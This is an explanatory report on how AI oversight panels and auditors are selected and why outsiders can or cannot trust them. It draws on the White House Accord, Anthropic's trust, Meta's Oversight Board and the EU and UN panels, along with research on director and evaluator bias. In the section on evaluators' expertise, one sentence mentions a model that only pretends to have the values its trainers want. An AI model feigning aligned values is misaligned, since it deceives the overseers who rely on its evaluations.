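# Selecting AI oversight panels that outsiders can trust

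## Why outsiders care how overseers are chosen

An AI oversight *panel* is any group that a company or government appoints to examine an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and report what it finds. Its members may be auditors, board members or scientific experts. The *developer* is the company or government body whose AI the panel oversees. The *appointer* is whoever decides who sits on the panel; a company that hires its own auditors is both developer and appointer. An *outsider* is a person, group or state that must rely on the panel's findings but does not trust the developer or the appointer.

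Oversight panels exist largely for outsiders. A developer can ask its own staff whether its model is safe, but it needs a panel if it wants other people to believe the answer. Choosing panel members is therefore harder than ordinary hiring, because the appointer has to find good people and also give strangers who will never meet them some reason to believe they are good.

### What outsiders cannot check

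Outsiders usually cannot test a panel's finding by repeating the work, because they have neither the model nor the evidence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a developer's reasons for not sharing everything: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore begun to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee, and the evaluators publish their conclusions.

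A dispute in late 2026 shows how little of the evidence outsiders can see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

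Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the full text. White (2026), replying as Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But White declined to hand over the omitted material, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish material does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

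Even if the committee gets its copy, other outsiders will be no better off. The committee itself would find the redacted evidence hard to assess, since METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anyone who accepts the published conclusion is relying on the evaluators' judgement as well as their honesty.

A developer's control over publication matters even when the developer doesn't use it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it altogether. The reviewers report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring, but outsiders have only the reviewers' word for it. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, outsiders might never have learned that it existed.

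One remedy is for evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that scientists elsewhere can form their own views, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. If evaluators release only an overall judgement, hardly anyone can tell a thorough investigation from a poor one, and the company can more easily get away with hiring "overly-friendly evaluators". Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, concedes that redactions will continue and that outside scientists will generally have to trust that the evaluators are not lying outright. Publishing more evidence therefore reduces how much trust outsiders need, but they still have to trust particular people.

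### What is left to judge by

Philosophers have long asked how a layperson can sensibly decide which expert to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

Secrecy weakens most of these kinds of evidence. Outsiders cannot follow an argument whose premises the developer has blacked out, and agreement from other experts adds little if they have not seen the evidence. Credentials can still be checked, but they bear mainly on competence. Goldman suggests that past record may be the best evidence, because time can turn a question for experts into one that anybody can answer. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but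 anyone there on that day will be able to tell. If a panel is supposed to warn of a catastrophe, though, outsiders need to decide whether to trust it before they can see whether it was right.

That leaves interests and biases, which Goldman considers among the easier facts to learn about an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues, which found that 38% of published reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when the sponsor was a nonprofit, against 5% when it was a drug company. Some of that gap could come from companies choosing to study their more promising drugs, rather than from bias. Even so, a reader who knew nothing about oncology would have had good reason to check who sponsored a report.

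Goldman's analysis of agreement among experts shows why a biased overseer gives outsiders little evidence. Suppose a developer announces that its system is safe, and a panel member agrees. The weight an outsider should give this agreement depends on how much more likely the member would be to agree if the announcement were true than if it were false. If the two probabilities are equal, the agreement adds nothing, however eminent the member. This applies even to members who sometimes disagree with the developer. Someone who backs it 80% of the time, or 40%, adds nothing if the rate is the same for true claims and false ones.

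An *ally* here is a candidate who would favour the developer whatever the evidence showed. An ally's vote for the developer gives an outsider no more assurance than the developer's original announcement, and nine such votes give no more than one.

The philosopher Guerrero asks what a layperson should think when all the experts may have biases, or when nobody knows which of them do, and calls these contexts of strategic expertise. An outsider looking at an AI panel is normally in this position. Scrutinizing each member may not help much, because a CV does not show loyalties or hopes of future work. The selection method is often easier to see. A person who could not evaluate an experiment on a language model can still understand that the company drew up the list of members by itself.

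### Three aims of selection

A selection method may produce competent members, who understand the systems they examine, and impartial members, whose conclusions follow the evidence no matter who benefits. It may also produce evidence of their impartiality that outsiders can check. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, and appointers tend to neglect the checkable evidence.

Anthropic names requirements for its evaluators that correspond to the first two. They need expertise, which includes knowing how a test can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to have the values its trainers want. They also need independence, which rules out, for example, owning shares in the company they evaluate. Independence is an imperfect stand-in for impartiality, because someone with no shares may still admire the company and someone with friends there may still report against it.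 Asking about ties is still useful because outsiders can sometimes look them up.

Panel members can be impartial without outsiders having good reason to believe it. In 2026 the United Nations' forty-member scientific panel on AI published its preliminary report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it secured its independence. They said they did not doubt the integrity of its prominent members, and they did not claim to have found *capture*, the state in which overseers serve the interests of those they oversee. The report named the funders but gave no amounts or conditions, and it contained no declarations of members' interests. It gave prominence to catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, but readers could not tell whether this reflected a considered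 ranking of the dangers or who happened to be on the panel. An outsider could not tell from the report alone whether the members were impartial.

The opposite failure is a biased panel that looks impartial. A developer could appoint professors who own no shares in it and have never taken its money, but whose sympathies it knows from years of private conversation. They would pass any check of declared interests. Goldman adds that bias can be hard to detect even when nobody is scheming. If a whole field shares a bias, a novice will struggle to notice it because the other experts they might consult share it too. Outsiders might well trust a biased panel of either kind more than an honest one that had kept poor records.

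### Who the outsiders are and what they fear

The public's simplest fear is that a panel will pass a dangerous system as safe. Few citizens will read an evaluation, so in practice legislators, journalists and campaigners question it on their behalf. Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasons for secrecy reinforced the concern that leading AI companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

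Critics of the industry also worry that a friendly panel will take the place of real regulation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's professionalism and candour but concludes flatly that it is not a meaningful check. Gyges notes that METR itself discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it refuses the companies' cash but accepts free use of their models. The post is a polemic, and parts of it have little to do with selection. Gyges argues that METR would be a weak check whoever worked there, because it has about 35 employees and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. The reasoning is still useful, because Gyges grants that the evaluators behave well but rejects them because of whom they know, what support they accept and who gave them access.

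Rival companies fear leaks, because the members of a panel that examines several developers learn each one's secrets. Anthropic's redactions show how seriously a developer takes the risk that others will learn its methods. Rivals also have reason to fear leniency. If several companies promise to slow down together, each depends on somebody to report when another cheats, and a panel that is lenient with one company puts those that kept their promise at a disadvantage.

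A government may suspect that a rival state's inspector is gathering intelligence, or that panel members will answer to the government that nominated them. Tucker and colleagues therefore treat independence from states separately from independence from industry. They draw a comparison with the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. An AI panel with the same procedure would be open to government influence even if it were fully independent of AI companies.

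Addressing one of these fears can make another worse. The critic would like nobody with industry ties on the panel, while the rival company would like people with a proven record of keeping commercial secrets, many of whom built that record in the industry. A government scientist might reassure their own government but alarm every other. A selection method therefore has to be credible to people who distrust the developer for different reasons and may also distrust one another.

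### A running example

A hypothetical panel has 9 seats and decides by majority, so 5 votes settle any question. Its members come from a *pool* of 60 eligible candidates, all of them qualified. Fifteen are allies of the developer, and the other 45 judge by the evidence. Outsiders know that the pool contains allies but not who they are.

If the developer picks the members and knows which candidates are its allies, it is certain to control the panel, because it needs 5 allies for a majority of the 9 seats and has 15 to choose from. It does better to appoint 5 allies with clean public records and give the other 4 seats to its best-known critics than to fill every seat with allies. The critics can argue and publish dissents, but they will lose every important vote by 5 to 4. The presence of known opponents on a panel is therefore rather weak evidence that the developer does not control it.

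The example also shows how much suspicion weakens a panel's finding. If each impartial member reaches the right answer 80% of the time, independently of the others, a panel of nine such members gets a yes-or-no question right about 98% of the time. (Real experts who read the same file tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower.) Suppose an outsider who thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe hears that the panel has found it safe. For simplicity, assume the panel contains either no allies or enough to control it.

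| Outsider's probability that allies control the panel | Belief that the system is safe, after a "safe" finding |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 25% | 79% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 100% | 50% |

An outsider who thinks there is a 50% chance that allies control the panel should raise their confidence in its finding only from 50% to 66%, even if the panel is impartial and did excellent work. The members' honesty alone cannot raise that confidence further, but evidence about how they were chosen can, by making control by allies seem less likely.

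Outsiders who suspect that the developer's allies control a panel should discount only its "safe" findings. A panel under the allies' control never finds against the developer, so an "unsafe" finding must have come from an impartial panel. That finding should lower an outsider's belief in safety to 2%, however strong their suspicion, unless they were already certain that the allies controlled the panel.

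The example leaves out the influence of smaller groups of allies. Five allies guarantee control of the panel, but with 4, an unsafe system still passes if even one of the 5 impartial members makes a mistake, which at 80% accuracy happens about two times in three. The example also has no candidates biased against the developer, though the developer's supporters might fear such candidates. And it assumes that loyalties don't change after selection. Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* describes three routes by which powerful interests capture officials: the selection of sympathetic people, pressure on officials' careers after they take office, and blind spots common to the whole class from which officials come. Counting allies in the pool would not detect the last two.

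The sections that follow keep the 60 candidates, the 15 allies and the 9 seats, and change only the selection method.

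## How members of current AI oversight bodies are chosen

Six large AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and each will choose its own, as in the version of the running example where the developer picks all nine members. Trustees, officials or governments have some say in choosing the members of other existing oversight bodies. For each body, an outsider would want to know who sets the membership criteria, who nominates, appoints, pays and removes members, and how much of this is public.

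### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour such as hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor separately assesses whether it does. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

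Under the accord, each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator to carry out independent assessments", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord does not define "independent", and it has no rules on who is qualified to audit an advanced AI model or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that earns most of its income from that company and still keep its promise. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could also cover both a large accounting firm and a small research nonprofit such as METR, although they have different skills and depend on developers in different ways.

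US law is much stricter about financial audits than the accord is about AI audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing a listed company's auditor. The accord gives the board committee a duty to oversee the AI auditor but no power to choose it, so a company's managers can pick the firm that will examine them. Sarbanes-Oxley also bars auditors from designing a client's financial information systems, because they would then be auditing their own work, and it created a public board to inspect audit firms.

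The timetable makes this more likely. On 3 December 2026 the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted deadlines, which appear in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, and it "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by the same day. (The White House's list of companies now has SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX owns.)

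A company can therefore meet every deadline even if it hires its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check, and before the committee that should supervise the auditor has met. Some of the six companies may already have a suitable committee, but the timetable doesn't require that committee to approve the hire. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

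The accord's commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that hired a lenient auditor would not break any rule in the accord. However, the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

The most detailed criticism of the auditor clause has come from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord does not settle who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Another might agree a narrow scope with its auditor, get a favourable report, and let customers mistake it for an endorsement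 of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships before work begins, and independent quality reviews of their assessments.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if such rules came in. This interest matters more for the remedies than for the diagnosis, because anyone can read a two-page document and see that a definition is missing. But rules that favour accredited firms could shut out unaccredited newcomers who understand the models better. Desai partly accepts this, writing that experience in technical evaluation or in assurance does not automatically qualify someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

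Another auditor asks for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), and openly gives the commercial reason that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The worry is reasonable despite the self-interest, because a firm that takes longer and finds more will have trouble winning work if a quick and friendly audit satisfies the accord.

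According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), one stated purpose of the accord is to give the public confidence that the technology is operating as intended. Yet none of its four layers requires a company to name its auditor, explain the choice or publish the findings. In the running example, an outsider who put the chance of control by allies at 50% would have no reason to lower it on learning that the developer had hired every member under the accord. A company could choose to give outsiders some evidence, for example by letting its independent directors choose the auditor and publishing the terms of the contract, but the accord doesn't require this.

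### Bodies that companies created

Some developers have tried to give up part of their control over who oversees them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees, has the right to elect some of the company's directors. Under the plan Anthropic announced in 2023, the number they could elect would grow over time to a majority of the board. The trustees do not test models or write public reports on them, but they affect oversight by helping to choose the board. Under the White House accord, a committee of that board is to receive the auditors' reports.

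Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after what the company described as a year-long search. It looked for people of strong character who understood the risks and benefits of AI and had no financial interest in Anthropic. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the company gave up the formal power to choose later trustees.

How much this reassures an outsider depends on who the founding members are. Suppose the developer in the running example names nine, five of them allies, and lets the members choose all later ones by majority vote. The allies can keep choosing other allies indefinitely, without further help from the developer. If all nine are impartial instead, the developer has given up much of its control, because it can't put allies on the panel later unless the members choose them by mistake. Both panels have the same rules, and after a few years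 the developer's appointees may all have left both panels. An outsider would have to look back at the first appointments to tell them apart, and even that might not be enough.

Because trustees must be independent, the trust lost two of its five original members within about seven months of Anthropic announcing them. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Governments and policy institutes also want to employ people who know enough to oversee an AI company.

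Under a fail-safe described in the 2023 announcement, a sufficiently large supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented the trust as an experiment, and it is sensible to have a way to fix an experiment that goes wrong. But the people able to use the fail-safe are those with the most money at stake. The announcement also did not give the size of the supermajority, so an outsider reading it could not tell how hard it would be to overrule the trustees.

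Meta's Oversight Board is older and has published more about its rules. It reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post on Facebook and Instagram, so it is not an AI safety panel, but its members now offer it as a source of lessons for AI. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on experience as a board member to assess what effective AI oversight would need. The board also addressed an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The board's members have some interest in their own model's success.

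Facebook (now Meta) picked the four co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which was supposed to be independent of the company. The company and the co-chairs then picked the next sixteen members together, and Facebook announced all twenty in May 2020. Under the charter, a committee of the board searches for candidates to fill later vacancies. The company and the public can propose candidates, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint the new members. The bylaws exclude current and former employees of the company.

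In the running example, a similar procedure would let the developer pick 4 members and then agree with those 4 on the other 5. If the first 4 are allies, their agreement is a formality. If they are impartial, the developer needs allies in all 5 remaining seats for a majority, and the 4 can prevent this by rejecting even one. But they must first recognise that a candidate is an ally, and they might approve all 5 in good faith if the developer proposed only well-qualified allies with clean records. The impartial members would be safer if they drew up their own list of candidates rather than only judging the developer's.

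Meta funds the board through the trust. It committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It cannot take back what it has put in, but it can decide whether to pay more when the money runs low. The trustees, whom Meta appoints, may remove board members for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decided a case, so members can rule against Meta without fear of dismissal. The charter, the bylaws and the members' names are all public, and the board publishes its decisions with reasons. Outsiders can't see how the first appointments were made, but they can check whether the board has ruled against Meta.

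On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outside experts, all of whom it had chosen itself. The council was to meet four times that year and advise on ethical questions about AI. Thousands of Google employees soon signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, then president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before its first meeting.

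The employees objected to James's views and to a company giving those views a formal role. They did not accuse James of being Google's ally in the sense of the running example. Google could have answered them better if it had first published criteria for membership and shown how each person met them. For instance, it might have explained that it wanted political breadth and how it had looked for it. Published criteria might not have saved the council, since many of the critics would have rejected any criteria that James could meet. But the argument would have been about the criteria, and Google could have had it before publicly naming eight people.

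### Public bodies

A government can take the choice of members away from developers. The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The panel can also formally alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, which gives members some influence over which models the office investigates.

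The European Commission selected the EU AI Act's scientific panel through an open call in which experts put themselves forward, and appointed 60 of them in June 2026. Article 68 of the Act requires members to have expertise in AI, to be able to work diligently and objectively, and to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Commission must also ensure fair representation of women and men and of different countries. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and each must make a public declaration of interests.

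The bar on ties to AI providers is the provision most directly aimed at capture. In the running example, suppose it excludes 10 of the 15 allies and 15 of the 45 impartial candidates. That leaves 35 candidates, of whom 5 are allies, so the share of allies falls from 25% to about 14%. But an appointer who knows who the allies are and wants them can still appoint all 5, a majority of the 9 seats. The rule would make a majority of allies impossible only if it excluded at least 11 of the 15. In this example, the rule also excludes a third of the impartial candidates, probably including some who know the most about how AI companies work.

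The bar would give outsiders little protection against a hostile appointer, but the Commission, not the developer, appoints this panel, and it has no obvious reason to pack it with friends of AI companies. Outsiders who distrust the Commission itself will be less reassured. An American developer might suspect it of favouring European competitors, and a campaigner might suspect it of going easy on the industry to attract investment. Neither can point to a separate body that checked the Commission's choices, because the Commission runs the call, picks the members and receives their advice.

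The rule on countries helps small member states that fear a panel full of French and German experts. But it doesn't make any individual member less likely to favour a developer, because experts from different countries can hope for work at the same American company.

The United Nations chooses the members of its scientific panel on AI in two stages. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees may not join. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications. Secretary-General António Guterres selected 40 of the applicants, about one in 65, and submitted the list to the Assembly for appointment.

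The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, but the Assembly was voting on all 40 names together, so Ukraine had no way to reject one person while accepting the other 39. (Some international inspection systems do let a state refuse an individual inspector.)

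Requiring two institutions to agree makes it harder for either to pack a panel, but the protection is weaker when the second can only accept or reject a complete list. If the Secretary-General's counterpart in the running example proposed 9 people, including 5 hidden allies, an assembly of governments would have to identify the allies and be willing to reject the whole panel over them. Most governments would probably approve it. Outsiders can easily check the recorded vote, but there was much more opportunity for favouritism earlier, when 2,600 applicants were cut to 40.

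Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden criticized the panel's preliminary report in July 2026. Dignum had served on the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, which recommended creating an international scientific panel, so it would be hard to dismiss the criticism as hostility to the whole idea. The Assembly had required members to disclose possible conflicts, but they can do this to the UN without the public seeing it, and the report contained no declarations. The EU's rule is better for outsiders on this point because it requires declarations to be published.

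The United States also tests AI models through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISSI is staffed by officials whom the government hires and pays, rather than by a panel of appointed experts. In November 2026 PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story based on unnamed sources, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the story, CAISSI is an independent division of the department, and the request raises concerns about that independence.

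This request did not change who hired or paid the officials. It may not have much changed who had power over them either, since the Commerce Secretary already answers to the president and some contact between a testing centre and the White House is normal. The greater harm is that outsiders are less able to see who is giving instructions. Someone who looked up CAISI's place in the government would find the Commerce Department and might never learn of the informal line to the White House. Informal instructions, such as phone calls, are also less likely than formal ones to leave documents that Congress can ask for.

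The request also matters because the White House brokered the companies' commitments under the accord and sets dates for them through its task force, and the president has called on the companies to police themselves. If CAISSI found that one of the six had a dangerous model, the finding could embarrass the White House as well as the company. Foreign governments would have had doubts about an American agency testing American models anyway, but the report gives Americans a reason to share them.

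The table compares the seven arrangements. "Developer" in its first row means each of the six companies that signed the accord.

| Body | Who sets the criteria | Who nominates | Who appoints | Money | Removal | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the White House accord | Developer; the accord requires only "independent" | Developer | Developer | Developer pays | Developer; no protection in the accord | The accord does not require publication |
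| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic | Anthropic's board at first, then the trustees | Anthropic's board at first, then the trustees | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | One-year terms; trustees decide on re-election | Names and an outline of the rules |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, in the charter and bylaws | Meta and the co-chairs at first, then a board committee | Trustees, whom Meta appoints | Meta pays through a trust | Trustees, for misconduct but not for decisions | Charter, bylaws, names and decisions |
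| Google's council (2019) | Google | Google | Google | Google sponsored the council | Google dissolved the whole council | Names and planned meetings |
| EU scientific panel | AI Act and Commission | Experts apply for themselves | Commission | EU budget; member states may pay fees for advice | Commission | Criteria, names and declarations of interest |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly | Secretary-General, after an open call | General Assembly | Report names the funders but not the amounts | Three-year terms | Names and the Assembly's vote; no declarations in the preliminary report |
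| CAISSI | US government | No nominations; ordinary government hiring | US government | US government | US government | Formal place in the Commerce Department; the press revealed the informal line |

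## How appointers, social ties and career prospects bias overseers

In four of the seven arrangements in the table, the developer chose the first members. This should worry outsiders to the extent that appointers' preferences, social ties and hopes of future work change what overseers decide. There is little direct evidence from AI, but economists have measured all three effects among company directors, professors and patent examiners, whose decisions are well documented.

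### Appointers pick people who already agree with them

A company's board of directors supervises its chief executive, and the main US stock exchanges require most directors to be independent of the company. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) studied independent directors who, before joining the board, had covered the company as stock analysts, publishing advice on whether to buy or sell its shares. Of their recommendations as analysts, 82% were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 57% for other analysts.

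The appointed analysts had been worse than their peers at judging stocks, so the companies are less likely to have chosen them for their expertise, a reasonable motive that might also have favoured optimists. Analysts who become directors are a small and unusual group, and some may have written favourable reports in the hope of a board seat. Whatever the motives, the companies got sympathetic directors who passed the legal test of independence.

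An AI developer could do the same thing by reading what candidates have published. Researchers who might serve on a panel have usually written papers and posts about AI risk, and many have given interviews. In the running example, the developer knows which 15 candidates are its allies. It might learn most of what it needs to identify them from a week of reading.

Directors also seem to go easier on a chief executive who was already in office when they joined. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of each board that had joined after the chief executive took office. Where this share was larger, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after poor results, and they were paid more. Some of this could reflect the kind of executive who stays long enough for the whole board to be replaced. Arbitrators also tend to favour the side that appointed them, as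 a later section explains.

### Honest appointers can recruit allies by asking around

*Homophily* is the tendency of people to associate with, recruit and favour people like themselves. It can fill a panel with allies even when the appointer wants impartial members, because appointers often find candidates by asking people they know.

Since 2003, US companies have had to disclose who recommended each new independent director. *Searching For Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2023) found that companies disclosed no source for 74% of them. Where companies named a source, it was a search firm in 44% of cases, a sitting independent director in 30%, and the chief executive or another executive in 20%. So about half of the known recommendations came from people already running or supervising the company. The true share may be higher, since a company has more reason to withhold the source when the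 chief executive suggested the director.

In the running example, suppose that allies make up 60% of the people an ally would recommend, but only 13% of the people an impartial candidate would recommend. An honest appointer who fills the 9 seats with names suggested by allies will get an allied majority about 73% of the time, compared with about 0.3% if the names come from impartial candidates. Nobody is trying to rig the panel in either case, but the result depends on whom the appointer asked first, which outsiders seldom learn.

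Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often AI evaluators, their funders and AI developers share staff or money, but individual cases show how close the ties can be. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. The foundation disclosed on its grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic. Christiano founded the research group that METR grew out of, and later served as one of Anthropic's trustees. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI.

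None of this is evidence that any of these people judged unfairly, and the foundation deserves credit for publishing the details. But much of the field grew out of a few overlapping circles of friends and colleagues. If an appointer asked two well-known people in the field for recommendations, both could easily suggest the same names, and the appointer might mistake this for independent agreement.

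### Social ties weaken oversight

The effect of friendship on an overseer's judgement is hard to measure because boards with many friends of the chief executive may differ from other boards in other ways. *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (Fracassi and Tate, 2012) addressed this by examining what happened when directors died or reached the company's retirement age, since these events have little to do with the company's performance.

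A study of 2,083 large US companies between 2000 and 2007 counted a director as tied to the chief executive if the two sat together on another board, had once worked for the same company, had attended the same school at the same time, or belonged to the same club or charity. A director can have any of these ties and still be legally independent. Companies whose chief executives had more protection from shareholders tended to appoint new directors with more ties to the chief executive.

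Fracassi and Tate studied cases in which a company lost an independent director to death or retirement. The director had such a tie in 151 cases and no tie in 816. They measured how the ratio of each company's market value to the book value of its assets changed from the year before the departure to two years after it. The ratio rose by about 10% when a tied director left and by about 1% when an untied one did. If ties made no difference, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in 18, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. Also, only 17 of the 151 tied directors had died. The rest had retired, which investors could have anticipated.

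The companies' behaviour fits the same explanation. Boards have to approve large acquisitions, and companies with many tied directors made more of them. Their bids cost their own shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than other companies' bids. The rise in company value after a tied director left occurred mainly where shareholders had weak rights, which suggests that friendly overseers do the most harm where little else restrains management. A developer with a friendly auditor would face few other checks under the White House accord.

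The best evidence on social ties comes from Spain, where a lottery assigned evaluators to candidates for academic posts. Between 2002 and 2006, academics who wanted a permanent post as an associate or full professor had to pass a national exam in their discipline. For each exam, officials drew seven evaluators at random from all eligible professors. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, studied 967 of these exams, with about 32,000 applications.

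Candidates who know more professors may also be better candidates. The lottery makes it possible to separate the effect of connections from the effect of quality. If two candidates each have a former thesis adviser in the lottery, and only one adviser is drawn for a committee, luck alone has given that adviser's former student a friendly evaluator. Zinovyeva and Bagues calculated how many ties each candidate could expect from the draw, and tested whether candidates who got more than that did better.

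About 11% of candidates succeeded overall. Having a thesis adviser or co-author on the committee added 9 percentage points to a candidate's chances, and having a colleague from the same university added 4. A weaker tie, such as having once sat together on a thesis committee, added 2. An adviser or co-author on the committee raised a candidate's chances about as much as being one standard deviation better on publications, citations and experience with doctoral students.

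Committees decided by majority, so one evaluator in seven with ties to a candidate could not promote that candidate alone. The evaluator must have persuaded the others or traded favours with them. In the running example, one or two allies on a panel of 9 could therefore do more damage than their votes alone would allow.

Evaluators with strong research records favoured their connections as much as evaluators with weak records did. The law required evaluators to withdraw if they had a very close personal connection with a candidate, but only 22 of the 832 professors assigned to judge their own doctoral students did so. Ties mattered most in the field of law, where publications in indexed journals made no apparent difference to a candidate's chances. Personal loyalty may have more influence where people don't agree on how to measure quality, and there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an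 AI model is.

### When a tie carries useful information

Someone who knows a candidate may simply know more about how good the candidate is. Zinovyeva and Bagues tested this by tracking promoted candidates' research for five years. Those who had an adviser, co-author or colleague on the committee published less than other successful candidates, both before and after the exam. Those with only a weak tie later did somewhat better than the rest, especially among new associate professors. In the published version of the study, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) conclude that evaluators' bias outweighs their extra information when ties are close, while weaker ties may improve the choice.

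Bramoullé and Huremović (2017), in *Promotion through Connections*, reanalysed the same exams with a method that needs no data on later careers. They reasoned that favours and information should affect promotions differently. A favour lowers the standard for every candidate with a tie. Extra information can help or hurt a candidate, because the committee may learn that someone with a weak record is brilliant or that someone with a strong record is lazy. If ties provide such information, promotions of candidates with ties will look more random to a researcher who sees only the written record.

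Their model treats everything the written record leaves out as a random amount with a bell-shaped distribution. In the table's invented example, this amount has a standard deviation of 1 unit, a favour is worth half a unit, and extra information raises the standard deviation to 1.25.

| Candidate's tie to the committee | Chance of promotion, record 1 unit below the bar | Chance of promotion, record 1 unit above the bar |
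|---|---|---|
| No tie | 16% | 84% |
| Tie that brings only a favour | 31% | 93% |
| Tie that brings only information | 21% | 79% |

A favour helps both weaker and stronger candidates, but information helps weaker candidates and slightly hurts stronger ones, who have more to lose from bad news. In the Spanish data, Bramoullé and Huremović found that both close and weak ties gave evaluators information about candidates for associate professor, whose abilities were still uncertain. Close ties also led to favours, which had a larger effect than the information. For candidates for full professor, whose work everyone could already read, they detected only favours, from both weak and close ties.

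So acquaintance seems most useful where there is little public record. UNSW BusinessThink's *Boardroom connections* reports a similar pattern for chief executives. Companies in continental Europe that hired chief executives with ties to the board did better than those that hired strangers, but ties added little in markets where an executive's record was already public.

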